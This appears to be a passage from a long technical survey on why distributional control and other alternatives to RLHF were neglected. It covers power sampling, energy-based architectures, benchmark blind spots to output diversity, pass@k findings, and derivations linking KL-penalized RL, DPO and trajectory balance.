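Theory partly supports the old worry that assistance games require too much computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the person and the assistant earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. This guarantee is of little use in Minecraft, because the algorithms' running time grows with the number of possible goals. AssistanceZero has no such guarantee, but it can exploit the regular structure of real houses.

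The Minecraft result suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of a suitable algorithm, because Laidlaw and colleagues designed the game to be affordable for academic laboratories, and AlphaZero had been available for years. It is still unclear how much computing the method would need for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues propose that one language model could play the person and another could judge whether the task was completed, so each training example would be an entire simulated conversation.

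### Sampling from a sharpened base model

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) returned to doing extra computation for each output, with no training. Its energy-based target weights each answer by p(x)^α, where p(x) is the answer's probability under the base model and α is 4. This sharpens the distribution by favouring answers that were already likely under the base model.

Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, has a different effect because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. Sharpening whole solutions with α = 2 gives the first solution a weight of 0.16 and the others 0.04 each, so the first opening gets 57% of the total. Sharpening only the choice of opening gives the two openings weights of 0.4² and 0.6², so the first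 gets 31%.

To sample from this target, Karan and Du used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. It generates a block of text, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version by comparing the two versions' weights. The comparison uses only the ratio of the weights, so Z cancels. With N rewrite attempts per block of B tokens, an answer of T tokens requires generating about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as usual. For N = 10, B = 192 and their average answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.8 times as many.

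The table compares Karan and Du's results on a 7-billion-parameter model with results on a 4-billion-parameter model from a later paper, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The numbers are percentages of correct answers. MATH-500 and AIME contain competition mathematics, HumanEval programming problems, and GPQA science questions. The third column shows low-temperature sampling for Karan and Du and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, for Zhang and colleagues.

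| Test | Base model | Low temperature or greedy | Sharpened sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (Karan and Du) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval (Karan and Du) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| GPQA (Karan and Du) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| MATH-500 (Zhang and colleagues) | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| AIME 2024 (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

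Karan and Du's sampling method came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the GRPO training did not cover. But lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, supplied 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH-500. They estimate that answering a set of questions with their method takes about as much generation as one round of GRPO training on a set of the same size. A laboratory does the GRPO training once, whereas the sampling method needs extra computation for every question.

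Other researchers soon found faster methods. *Power-SMC* (2026) calls the original sampler impractically slow and replaces it with one that develops many candidates in parallel, which is 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated rewriting and reproduces Karan and Du's main conclusion, though its gains are smaller on a model already trained with GRPO. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how to train a policy to imitate the sharpened distribution, which moves the extra computation back to training.

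Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that reducing the compute needed for sampling would not be enough on harder problems. On AIME, the method was no better overall than greedy decoding and fell far short of GRPO. The share of responses without a final answer also rose, from 12% to 22%. They tested the original sampler with one main configuration, so a closer approximation of the same target might do better. But the target gives more weight to answers that are likely under the base model, and on difficult problems those may be wrong.

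### Energy-based architectures and the hardware lottery

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) revived energy-based models for a different purpose, as an architecture for pretraining. The network assigns an energy to a context paired with a guess at what comes next. It starts from a random guess and improves it in small steps that lower the energy. Training has to account for how each step changes the next, which requires gradients of gradients.

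Gladstone and colleagues' energy-based models improved up to 35% faster than a standard transformer as data, model size and other resources increased, though the advantage was slight when resources were measured by total computation. Despite improving faster, the energy-based model was still behind in one direct comparison, with a pretraining perplexity of 33.4 against the transformer's 31.4. The researchers acknowledge that their models take more computation to train and run, and they tested none above 800 million parameters. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) puts the computation for one prediction by a small model of this type at seven ordinary passes through the network, on an input twice as long.

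Nobody seems to have independently replicated these scaling results, but another group has tested a related design. In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained energy-based models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. On one training corpus, the largest averaged 44.7% on 19 tests, compared with 39.8% for a conventional model of the same depth. Their main comparisons match the amount of training data but not computation, so they do not show whether the improvement justifies the extra computation. The relative amount of computation also varies by task. On three kinds of puzzle, *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) reports a range from 15% less training computation than a rival method to 3.7 times as much.

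None of these models learns from human preferences, so they are weak evidence about energy-based targets in alignment. But they illustrate an argument from Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Pu and colleagues found that the standard software for splitting a model across several processors did not readily support gradients of gradients, so each of their models had to fit in one processor's memory. Conventional transformers don't face this limit, because developers have spent years building software for them.

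The same argument helps explain the appeal of DPO, which runs on ordinary fine-tuning software. It also fits Power-SMC, which is fast partly because it reorganizes the calculation for processors that handle many candidates at once. But it does not explain well why distributional control was abandoned. DPG uses the same basic operations as policy gradient methods and needs no gradients of gradients, so hardware that suited PPO also suited DPG.

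### Preferences during pretraining

Another neglected approach, useful for comparison, brings human preferences into pretraining itself. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) proposed training a model on both good and bad text, with labels to tell them apart, and then asking it for the good kind. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) developed the idea further with larger models and synthetic training text.

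*The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a forum post by an advocate of the approach, reports that both papers found the approach clearly better than adding the same kind of training afterwards. The post also suggests that the approach largely solves the problem of making an AI system adopt the intended goals. Better results in two sets of experiments cannot establish that, particularly for systems more capable than the ones tested.

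Cost is a plausible reason for slow adoption here. Labelling the data adds relatively little to the cost of a pretraining run that a laboratory was going to do anyway, but changing the labels later means repeating the run. A developer who revises a model's intended behaviour ten times would need ten rounds of pretraining instead of ten much cheaper rounds of fine-tuning. The post acknowledges that repeated pretraining would be slow and expensive, and suggests experimenting with fine-tuning first and moving only the final version into pretraining. This would remove much of the extra cost if results from fine-tuning carry over to pretraining.

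### The cost of trying distributional control

Distributional control had no comparable obstacle. Khalifa and colleagues' longest pointwise run used about 144 processor-hours, a small amount for a major laboratory even in 2020. A test on a larger model would have taken more computing, and rare features would have required large batches. But the developer could have stopped after a modest experiment if the results were poor.

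Staff time was a more serious expense. Someone would have had to define the features, choose the desired averages, adapt the code to a large model and check that the policy had not lost other abilities. RLHF also took a great deal of work, including hiring people to compare thousands of answers, but laboratories accepted it because they expected it to produce a more helpful assistant. Computing cost can explain why they preferred one method of making an assistant helpful to another, but not why they placed so little value on controlling the statistics of a model's outputs that few of them tried.

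## The view that benchmarks hid what the methods offered

Laboratories may have placed little value on the statistics of a model's outputs because most benchmarks grade one output at a time and report the average. Distributional control changes the whole set of outputs. On this view, its benefits never showed up in the scores that developers compared, and the methods that won were judged by tests that could not have favoured any others.

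### Two models with the same score

A typical benchmark grades the model's answer to each prompt using an answer key, a program or a human rater, then averages the grades. The grade for one answer does not depend on the model's other answers, so the score has the same limitation as a fixed reward on single outputs.

Suppose people ask for a name for a bakery, and ten possible names each have an average rating of 8 out of 10. Model A always gives the same name, while model B gives each of the ten 10% of the time, so both models score 8. Suppose also that each person has one favourite among the ten, and that each name is the favourite of 10% of people. On the first request, both models give 10% of people their favourite. After ten separate requests from each person, model A has still given only 10% of people their favourite, while model B has given 65% of them theirs (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

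The narrower model can even have the higher average. If model A's name is rated 8.1 and the other nine are each rated 8, model A scores 8.1 and model B scores 8.01. A developer who chooses by score will pick model A and give up nine names for a gain of 0.09 points.

A benchmark that counted only successes would likewise have ranked PPO above GDC in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, even though PPO's samples were repetitive. Khalifa and colleagues did report diversity scores, so readers could see GDC's advantage. But RLHF became the method to copy because raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs, and those raters judged individual answers.

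The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* argues that existing benchmarks for the language models of 2024 "consider datapoints in isolation", so they do not penalize mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few kinds. The essay says it is unsurprising that developers gave the problem low priority.

### How benchmarks pick winners

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) described more generally how a method can lose for reasons other than its quality. They ranked more than 55 models by their scores on every possible selection of tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first at least once. Rankings of the top three models were even less stable, and almost 60 of the 70 disagreed with one another. They found similar instability in computer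 vision and in reinforcement learning from recorded data.

Dehghani and colleagues also described how an early advantage grows. Reviewers ask for results on established benchmarks, so researchers use those benchmarks even when others would suit their method better. Successful methods then attract more tuning and follow-up work, and a new approach has to compete with methods that have been refined for years. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require comparing two or more pieces of text, which favours architectures that process them together. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them used GLUE.

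This account fits the history of DPG, which lacked a baseline until 2022 while many groups were improving PPO. But the evidence for the lottery comes from swapping one set of tasks that score each output separately for another such set. No selection of SuperGLUE tasks could have measured gender balance, which is a property of many outputs together. Many of the SuperGLUE models were also variants of one architecture, so small differences in score may have been enough to reorder them. The experiments show that rankings change easily when the tasks change, but they don't show that distributional control would have won on a different selection.

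Better dataset selection would not necessarily help either. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) looks for small groups of datasets that rank models in the same order as a full collection. This reduces the testing needed, but a smaller benchmark chosen this way still omits anything the full collection fails to measure.

### What pass@k brought to light

Researchers first used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to evaluate code. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 10, the first model still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%.

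*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images, and most of the mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when k was small, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Two trained models known for strong results on competition problems started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind.

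The same pattern appeared within a single training run. Average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have seen steady progress and missed the decline. On Minerva, training a 7-billion-parameter model increased the number of problems it almost always solved and also the number it never solved.

A model can reach the right numerical answer by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved, where accuracy was below 5%. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's wide coverage, though the check included few problems.

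Simple remedies did not close the gap. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's helped only a little. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave nearly the same results. With distillation, however, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat the base model at every k tested.

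### Disputes about the finding

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the idea that reinforcement learning is limited to what the base model can already do. It attributes the limit to standard training, which gets no useful signal from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one less than 1% of the time. The paper argues that a curriculum, in which developers plan the order or difficulty of the training problems, can make such problems learnable. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually surpass the base model, so their result is best read as a description of the standard methods of early 2025.

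A different objection concerns pass@k itself, which rises with accuracy as well as with variety. A model that knows only one solution to a problem and gets it right half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6%. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, separated the two with problems that have several correct solutions and a program that identifies which one the model found. If q_c is the share of a model's correct answers that use solution c, their diversity score is

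1 − Σ q_c²

which is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. For the bakery names, model A would score 0 and model B would score 0.9.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem, and its solutions became less diverse in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem type. In the most extreme case, the number of programming problems (out of 128) that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22.

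Seven leading commercial and open-weight models got 99% of the easier problems right but had an average diversity score of only 0.23. One small model with under 2 billion parameters scored 0.57 for diversity but solved only 27%. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs under set rules, all 1,024 of its answers were correct. It would get full marks on an accuracy benchmark, even though eight attempts at a problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. d'Aliberti and colleagues could not test the leading models before training, so these figures do not show that reinforcement learning caused their low diversity.

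They also proposed a remedy that stores one example of each correct solution found during training and trains the policy on all the stored examples equally. Apart from a division by answer length, the added loss is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the stored solutions and the policy, so it is a form of distribution matching that uses the forward KL. Adding this loss to a standard reward-maximizing method improved both accuracy and diversity at all three model sizes tested. The same paper therefore introduced both a benchmark that counted different solutions and a method for producing them, as one would expect if the benchmark explanation were right.

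Still, neither set of experiments included distributional control, so they show that per-output scores hid a drawback of the winning methods, but not that the neglected methods would have avoided it. How much this drawback matters also depends on how people use the model. A base model that needs 128 attempts is useful when a program can pick out the correct answer, but someone who asks once and cannot check the reply is better off with the trained model.

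### The reply that nobody needed the diversity

Benchmarks may have left out diversity because developers did not want it. Researchers argued about this in 2022, after Korbak and a colleague posted an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. The two objected that a language model trained only to maximize reward would, at the optimum, write only the single highest-scoring text. They argued that nobody would want such a model, even if the reward were perfect.

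Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that developers often should want a policy with no randomness, because the best action is not random. If someone needs several attempts at a problem, the developer can reward each attempt for succeeding given that the earlier ones failed. An answer then gets less reward the more it resembles earlier ones, so the policy learns to vary its answers. Christiano thought such uses were a minority, and doubted that staying close to web text was a good way to get ten different answers. He thought the KL penalty was mainly meant to keep the policy exploring and to stop it from changing faster than the reward model could keep up.

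In the bakery example, this argument holds only if the assistant remembers its earlier suggestions. It can then go through the ten names in order and suggest every customer's favourite within ten requests, whereas random choice would do so for only 65% of customers. Without that memory, a fixed answer matches the favourite of only 10%, so randomness helps. Christiano acknowledged this exception, and it is the usual situation for distributional control. A service that writes biographies for thousands of separate users has no shared memory, so for identical prompts it can reach a 50% share of women only by choosing at random.

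Christiano thought developers could extend reward maximization by putting diversity into the reward, but he expected this to be difficult in the short run. Arabi and colleagues' group scores apply the idea to simple cases and support his view that it can be done, but they came four years later.

Jacob Hilton, who like Christiano had worked on InstructGPT, argued that RLHF at the time changed models only slightly, so any method that raised the reward while limiting how far the policy moved could probably be made to work. With suitable settings, he added, PPO might not even need a KL penalty. Korbak found this plausible but replied that most such methods limit change through an implicit KL penalty. He also argued that better exploration would not prevent collapse, because "the optimal policy itself is the problem".

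Korbak defended the original distribution less for its variety than because he distrusted the reward model. Text from the web may already reflect much of what people know and value. If so, the reward model for a policy that stays close to that text only needs to be accurate on similar text. Another participant agreed that staying close to existing data helps prevent a policy from exploiting bad feedback. This is a good argument for a KL penalty, but RLHF already had one, so the argument gave developers little reason to adopt DPG.

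Korbak eventually traced the disagreement to what people want a language model to be. Someone who wants a decision-maker may value the original distribution only as a means to an end, while someone who wants a source of knowledge and common sense may value it for its own sake. A program that repairs software is closer to a decision-maker, and a simulation of how people answer surveys is closer to a source of knowledge.

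The exchange took place after OpenAI had published InstructGPT, so it cannot show why the company chose its recipe. But it shows that two people who had worked on that recipe understood the case for preserving the distribution and gave reasons for rejecting much of it. This counts against the idea that benchmarks alone kept people from noticing the issue.

### A test on moral questions

Distribution matching seems well suited to moral dilemmas, since people can defend more than one answer. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FlowRL and four reward-maximizing methods on MoReBench, a benchmark that grades moral reasoning against checklists written by people. An answer's score is the weighted share of desirable points it covers minus the weighted share of undesirable ones, so it ranges from −1 to 1. One part of the benchmark contains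 practical dilemmas, and the other tests reasoning within a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism.

The table shows the average score of a single answer. REINFORCE++ and DAPO are both refinements of policy gradient training.

| Method | Dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B | Dilemmas, Llama-3.1-8B | Theories, Qwen2.5-7B | Theories, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
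| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment does not inherently require algorithms that preserve diversity. DAPO came first in all four columns, but FlowRL, which uses distribution matching, beat PPO and GRPO in each. DAPO led GRPO, from which it derives, by 0.13 to 0.21, and led FlowRL by 0.02 to 0.11. Changing the details of a reward-maximizing method therefore mattered more than switching from the best such method to distribution matching.

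Like other per-output benchmarks, these scores don't measure variety across answers. The researchers also report an average over eight answers, which reduces noise but has the same expected value as the score of one answer, so it gives no credit for variety. They nevertheless take FlowRL's failure to gain from averaging as a sign that its diversity did not help. A better test would have been to count the different defensible positions among the eight answers.

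They also examined diversity directly by mapping high-scoring answers by meaning for six cases from the moral and mathematical benchmarks. The moral answers clustered more tightly than the mathematical ones. If that holds generally, a diverse policy has little to gain on moral questions. However, a checklist that adds points for each consideration may favour answers that cover them all, so the clustering could come partly from the grading. The training rewards came from a small model trained to imitate GPT-5's grades, which agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of judgments for the dilemmas but only 69% for the theories. The study is good evidence that distribution matching is unnecessary for high scores on this benchmark, but weak evidence about whether people would benefit from a wider range of answers.

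### Where the whole distribution matters

Some tasks require outputs that are correct as a set. One is using language models in place of human participants in surveys and psychology experiments. Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* explains that this works only if the simulated population captures the variety of concepts among real people, and warns that alignment training reduces the variety in models.

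Grading each output separately can favour a model that represents people's preferences less well. Suppose 60% of survey respondents prefer trains to planes and 40% prefer planes. A model that always chooses trains matches a randomly selected respondent 60% of the time. A model that chooses trains 60% of the time and planes 40% of the time matches only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. An accuracy test would favour the first model, although it never chooses what 40% of respondents prefer and the second reproduces the survey's proportions exactly.

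Bias is a similar case. One biography cannot show whether a model writes about women 7% or 50% of the time, but a simple test with 1,000 biographies would estimate the share with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Developers could have run such a test in 2020, so technical difficulty does not explain its absence from the standard benchmarks. Agreeing on the right share is harder. Some people would want half, others the share in a particular profession, and others the share in historical records. Accuracy in mathematics involves no such choice, so it is easier to turn into a common benchmark.

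When people disagree on a question, a developer can often avoid the problem by training the model to describe several positions in one answer, which ordinary per-output grading can reward. This doesn't work when the model simulates a survey respondent or invents the subject of a biography, because each output has to settle on one option. The case for distributional control is therefore strongest when many separate outputs together have to represent a population. That is a much narrower purpose than that of the general-purpose assistant laboratories were trying to build in 2022.

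## The view that the methods were absorbed rather than abandoned

Developers who never tried distributional control may have been doing distribution matching anyway. On this view, the standard recipe already contained the useful parts of the neglected methods under other names, so developers lost little by leaving out the rest. The argument rests on several mathematical equivalences, most of them short enough to check by hand.

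### A KL penalty implies a target

In RLHF, the developer trains the policy π to raise

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π, a)

where the average is over the policy's own texts, a is the base model and β is the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues proved that this is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to an energy-based target, p(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Substituting p into the divergence gives

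KL(π, p) = E[log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β] + log Z = log Z − J(π)/β

Since Z does not depend on the policy, any change to the policy that raises J lowers the divergence. J reaches its maximum, β log Z, when the policy equals p.

In the earlier example, β = 1 and a reward of ln 9 give a target that raises a feature from 10% to 50% of texts. A policy that matches the target has an average reward of 1.10 and a penalty of 0.51, so J is 0.59, which equals log Z. A policy that always includes the feature has a reward of 2.20 and a penalty of 2.30, so J is −0.10. The difference between the two J values, 0.69, is the second policy's divergence from the target.

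The theorem assumes an explicit penalty. Some developers instead stop training once the policy has moved a certain distance, or rely on PPO's limits on each update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that the formal result probably does not extend to these implicit restraints, but that this probably matters little in practice. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which, at the same distance from the base model, an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score without raising the true reward. The theorem does not cover recipes with no penalty, such as those in four of the 13 reports that Pan read.

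### The target as a Bayesian posterior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the target using Bayes's rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. The base model is the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) is the likelihood.

Suppose the base model writes three texts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chances that readers find them inoffensive are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance and β = 1, each text's weight is its probability times its chance of being inoffensive, which gives 0.45, 0.15 and 0.02. Dividing by their sum, Z = 0.62, gives 73%, 24% and 3%. These are the probabilities of the three texts given that the base model has written something inoffensive, and Z is the probability that it does so. J is a lower bound on log Z, and fitting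 a distribution by raising such a bound is called variational inference.

This reading separates the choice of target from the method of approximating it. A model can behave badly because the target describes the wrong behaviour or because the policy fails to match the target. GDC fell short on gender balance mostly because its policy did not match the target. This reading also treats training a policy and filtering a base model's outputs as two ways of approximating the same posterior.

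Korbak, Perez and Buckley also argue that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. They say that maximizing reward without a KL term makes the policy collapse, while GDC works without being reinforcement learning. The argument looks weaker now that laboratories train useful reasoning models with no explicit KL term. The evidence on GDC also came from small models.

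The Bayesian interpretation is also less natural for a learned reward model, because its scores are not the log-probability of any particular event. Halving β doubles the strength of the "evidence" even though the raters have given no new preferences. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings.

### How DPO removes Z

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the same target. For an answer y to a prompt x, the target is π*(y|x) = a(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Solving for the reward gives

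r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/a(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so Z(x) cancels:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(β log[π*(y|x)/a(y|x)] − β log[π*(y′|x)/a(y′|x)])

DPO puts the policy being trained in place of π* and adjusts it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose β = 1 and the base model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4. If the policy gives both 0.3, it has multiplied the first by 1.5 and the second by 0.75, which implies that raters choose the first answer two thirds of the time. If they choose it 80% of the time, training will adjust the policy until the first multiplier is four times the second.

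This substitution does not restrict which preferences DPO can represent. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change how they compare, and DPO in effect chooses the constant for each prompt that makes Z(x) equal to 1.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on writing positive film reviews, using a classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO could use the true reward directly. The two methods have the same optimum, so the difference must come from how well each approximates it.

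DPO also provides the clearest evidence of direct influence. Rafailov and colleagues cite four earlier works for the form of the target. Two are from the group that developed distributional control, and they cite those two again on how much computation it takes to estimate Z. But the formula did not originate with distributional control, since the oldest of the four works is a 2007 paper on robot control by Peters and Schaal.

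### DPO as inverse reinforcement learning

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated the derivation one token at a time. The state s is the text so far, s′ is the text after the next token, and V is the value of a state, counting future rewards and penalties. If a policy is optimal, the reward for each token must be

r(s, token) = β log[π(token|s)/a(token|s)] + V(s) − V(s′)

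This is the maximum-entropy IRL formula for rewards that fit an observed policy, except for the scale β and the added base model. When the rewards are summed over a whole answer, the only value term left is the prompt's. It equals β log Z(x) and cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt.

Every language model is therefore optimal for some token-level reward, and DPO trains the model so that its implied reward best explains the raters' choices. One network represents both the policy and its reward, so DPO avoids the compute-intensive reinforcement learning problem in the inner loop of classical IRL.

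The derivation also gives each token its own implied reward. If training doubles the probability of one token and leaves the others unchanged, that token's reward is β log 2 and the other rewards are zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO could assign credit to particular parts of an answer even though raters had judged only whole answers. They also improved a DPO model's outputs with beam search, which keeps several likely partial answers at each step.

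DPO keeps the mathematics of IRL but learns from comparisons instead of the usual demonstrations. Under Sun and van der Schaar's stricter definitions, it would count as preference-based learning.

### Trajectory balance and reverse KL

FlowRL appeared to offer a different objective from RLHF. Its trajectory balance loss squares the gap δ(y) = log π(y) − log p(y) between an answer's log-probabilities under the policy and the target. The gradient of ½δ² for one answer is δ∇log π, and its average over the policy's own samples is

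Σ π(y) δ(y) ∇log π(y)

The reverse KL is Σ π(y) δ(y), and its gradient is

Σ π(y) δ(y) ∇log π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇log π(y)

The last sum is zero because probabilities always add up to one, so the two expected updates are identical. Leaving out the ½ doubles the update without changing its direction. The proof assumes that each update treats the sampled answers as fixed, which is normal in this kind of training.

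*Trajectory balance* (2022), which introduced the loss, contains a version of this result in its appendix. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) and *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) add that the two methods differ only in their baselines when the samples come from the current policy. In that setting, FlowRL's loss and KL-penalized reward maximization have the same expected update for the same reward and penalty. FlowRL's advantage over GRPO must therefore come from other differences, such as penalty strength, lower variance, division by answer length or reuse of older samples.

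The equivalence fails when the samples come from another source. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time and the target is an even split. The gradient pushes the share of correct answers up with a strength of 1.39 on the policy's own samples, and 2.58 if half the samples are correct answers from elsewhere. The loss still has its minimum at the target as long as the samples cover every answer the target allows, which is useful when one set of machines generates answers and another trains on them.

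*f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) identifies a version of this loss in the training of Kimi K1.5 and K2, two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This version still matches the policy to a target distribution, but the target changes during training because the reference is the policy that generated the latest samples. With the reward from the 10% example, a policy that matched its target exactly in every round would include the feature in 50% of texts after one round, 90% after two and 99% after three.

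### Language models as energy-based models

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, proved more broadly that any autoregressive model, the standard kind that predicts one token at a time, can in principle be converted exactly into an energy-based model and back.

Suppose the weights are 4 for "blue sky", 2 for "blue sea", 1 for "red sky" and 1 for "red sea". The chance of starting with "blue" is 6/8, and the chance that "sky" follows is 4/6. Multiplying them gives 4/8, the share of the total weight that belongs to "blue sky". In general, the autoregressive score of a token is

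q(s, token) = r(s, token) + V(s′)

where r is the token's immediate contribution to the log-weight and V(s′) is the logarithm of the total weight of all possible continuations. A model that predicts one token at a time can therefore plan ahead, because the right score already takes every continuation into account.

Converting q to r is quick and can be done for all tokens in parallel, but converting r to q requires a sum over continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. Blondel and colleagues describe reinforcement learning after pretraining as a way to avoid this sum by training an autoregressive model to approximate the energy-based one. They bound the resulting KL divergence by twice the maximum length times the largest error in q, which is 2 nats for 1,000 tokens and a maximum error of 0.001.

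Blondel and colleagues ran experiments on tiny models for which they could compute Z exactly, and both kinds reached the same minimum loss. The proof that the two kinds are equally powerful assumes that the models can represent any function. For a real network, r might be easy to learn and q very hard, and the paper does not settle how the two compare.

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, emphasize that the energy-based optimum comes from the KL-penalized objective, whether the developer uses PPO, GRPO or DPO. For verifiable rewards, they show that the policy's remaining divergence from the target depends only on accuracy if training changes the odds of a correct answer but not the relative probabilities among correct answers or among wrong ones. For example, if the policy is right 60% of the time and the target 90%, the divergence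 is 0.31 nats. The loss of solution diversity that d'Aliberti and colleagues measured suggests that real training often breaks this condition.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) extends the energy-based description to image generators, word embeddings, planning and IRL. A description that fits so many methods is useful for finding connections between them, but it is weak evidence that one method absorbed another. Every autoregressive model was already energy-based in this sense before anyone used RLHF, so fitting the description cannot show that RLHF preserved what developers wanted from energy-based targets.

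### What the winning recipe left out

Distributional control let the developer choose the target freely. Korbak and colleagues point out that RLHF's target follows from the reward and β rather than being a "free and explicit choice", and that β has no clear meaning of its own. In principle, a developer can reach any target p within the range of the base model a by setting the reward to β log(p(x)/a(x)). But the developer must first write down p, a step RLHF omits.

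Constraints on the whole set of outputs were not carried over either. Suppose raters have no preference between biographies of women and biographies of men, and the reward model learns this correctly. The rewards then don't change the balance, and the KL penalty preserves it, so if the base model writes about women 7.4% of the time, the target distribution has the same share. The developer also can't learn what the overall share should be by comparing two biographies.

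Researchers have since returned to matching statistics, though outside the standard recipe. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) train a model so that the features of its generated text match those of reference completions. Without using a reward, their method equalled reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on accuracy and achieved better perplexity. This suggests that the standard recipe left out something useful. But the method takes its target statistics from example texts, as maximum-entropy IRL does, so a developer who wanted gender balance would need balanced examples.

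The winning recipe also fixed the divergence. GDC used the forward KL and RLHF the reverse. This makes no difference if the policy can match the target perfectly, but real policies cannot. Fawkes and Hartford show how to replace the squared loss with one for any divergence in a large family. For the forward KL, their formula gives

δ + exp(−δ) − 1

The forward version of the loss is 6.7 if the policy gives an answer a tenth of its target probability, and 1.4 if the policy gives it ten times the target. The squared loss, ½δ², is 2.65 in both cases. The forward version therefore pushes the policy much harder than the squared loss does to raise the probability of answers it underweights.

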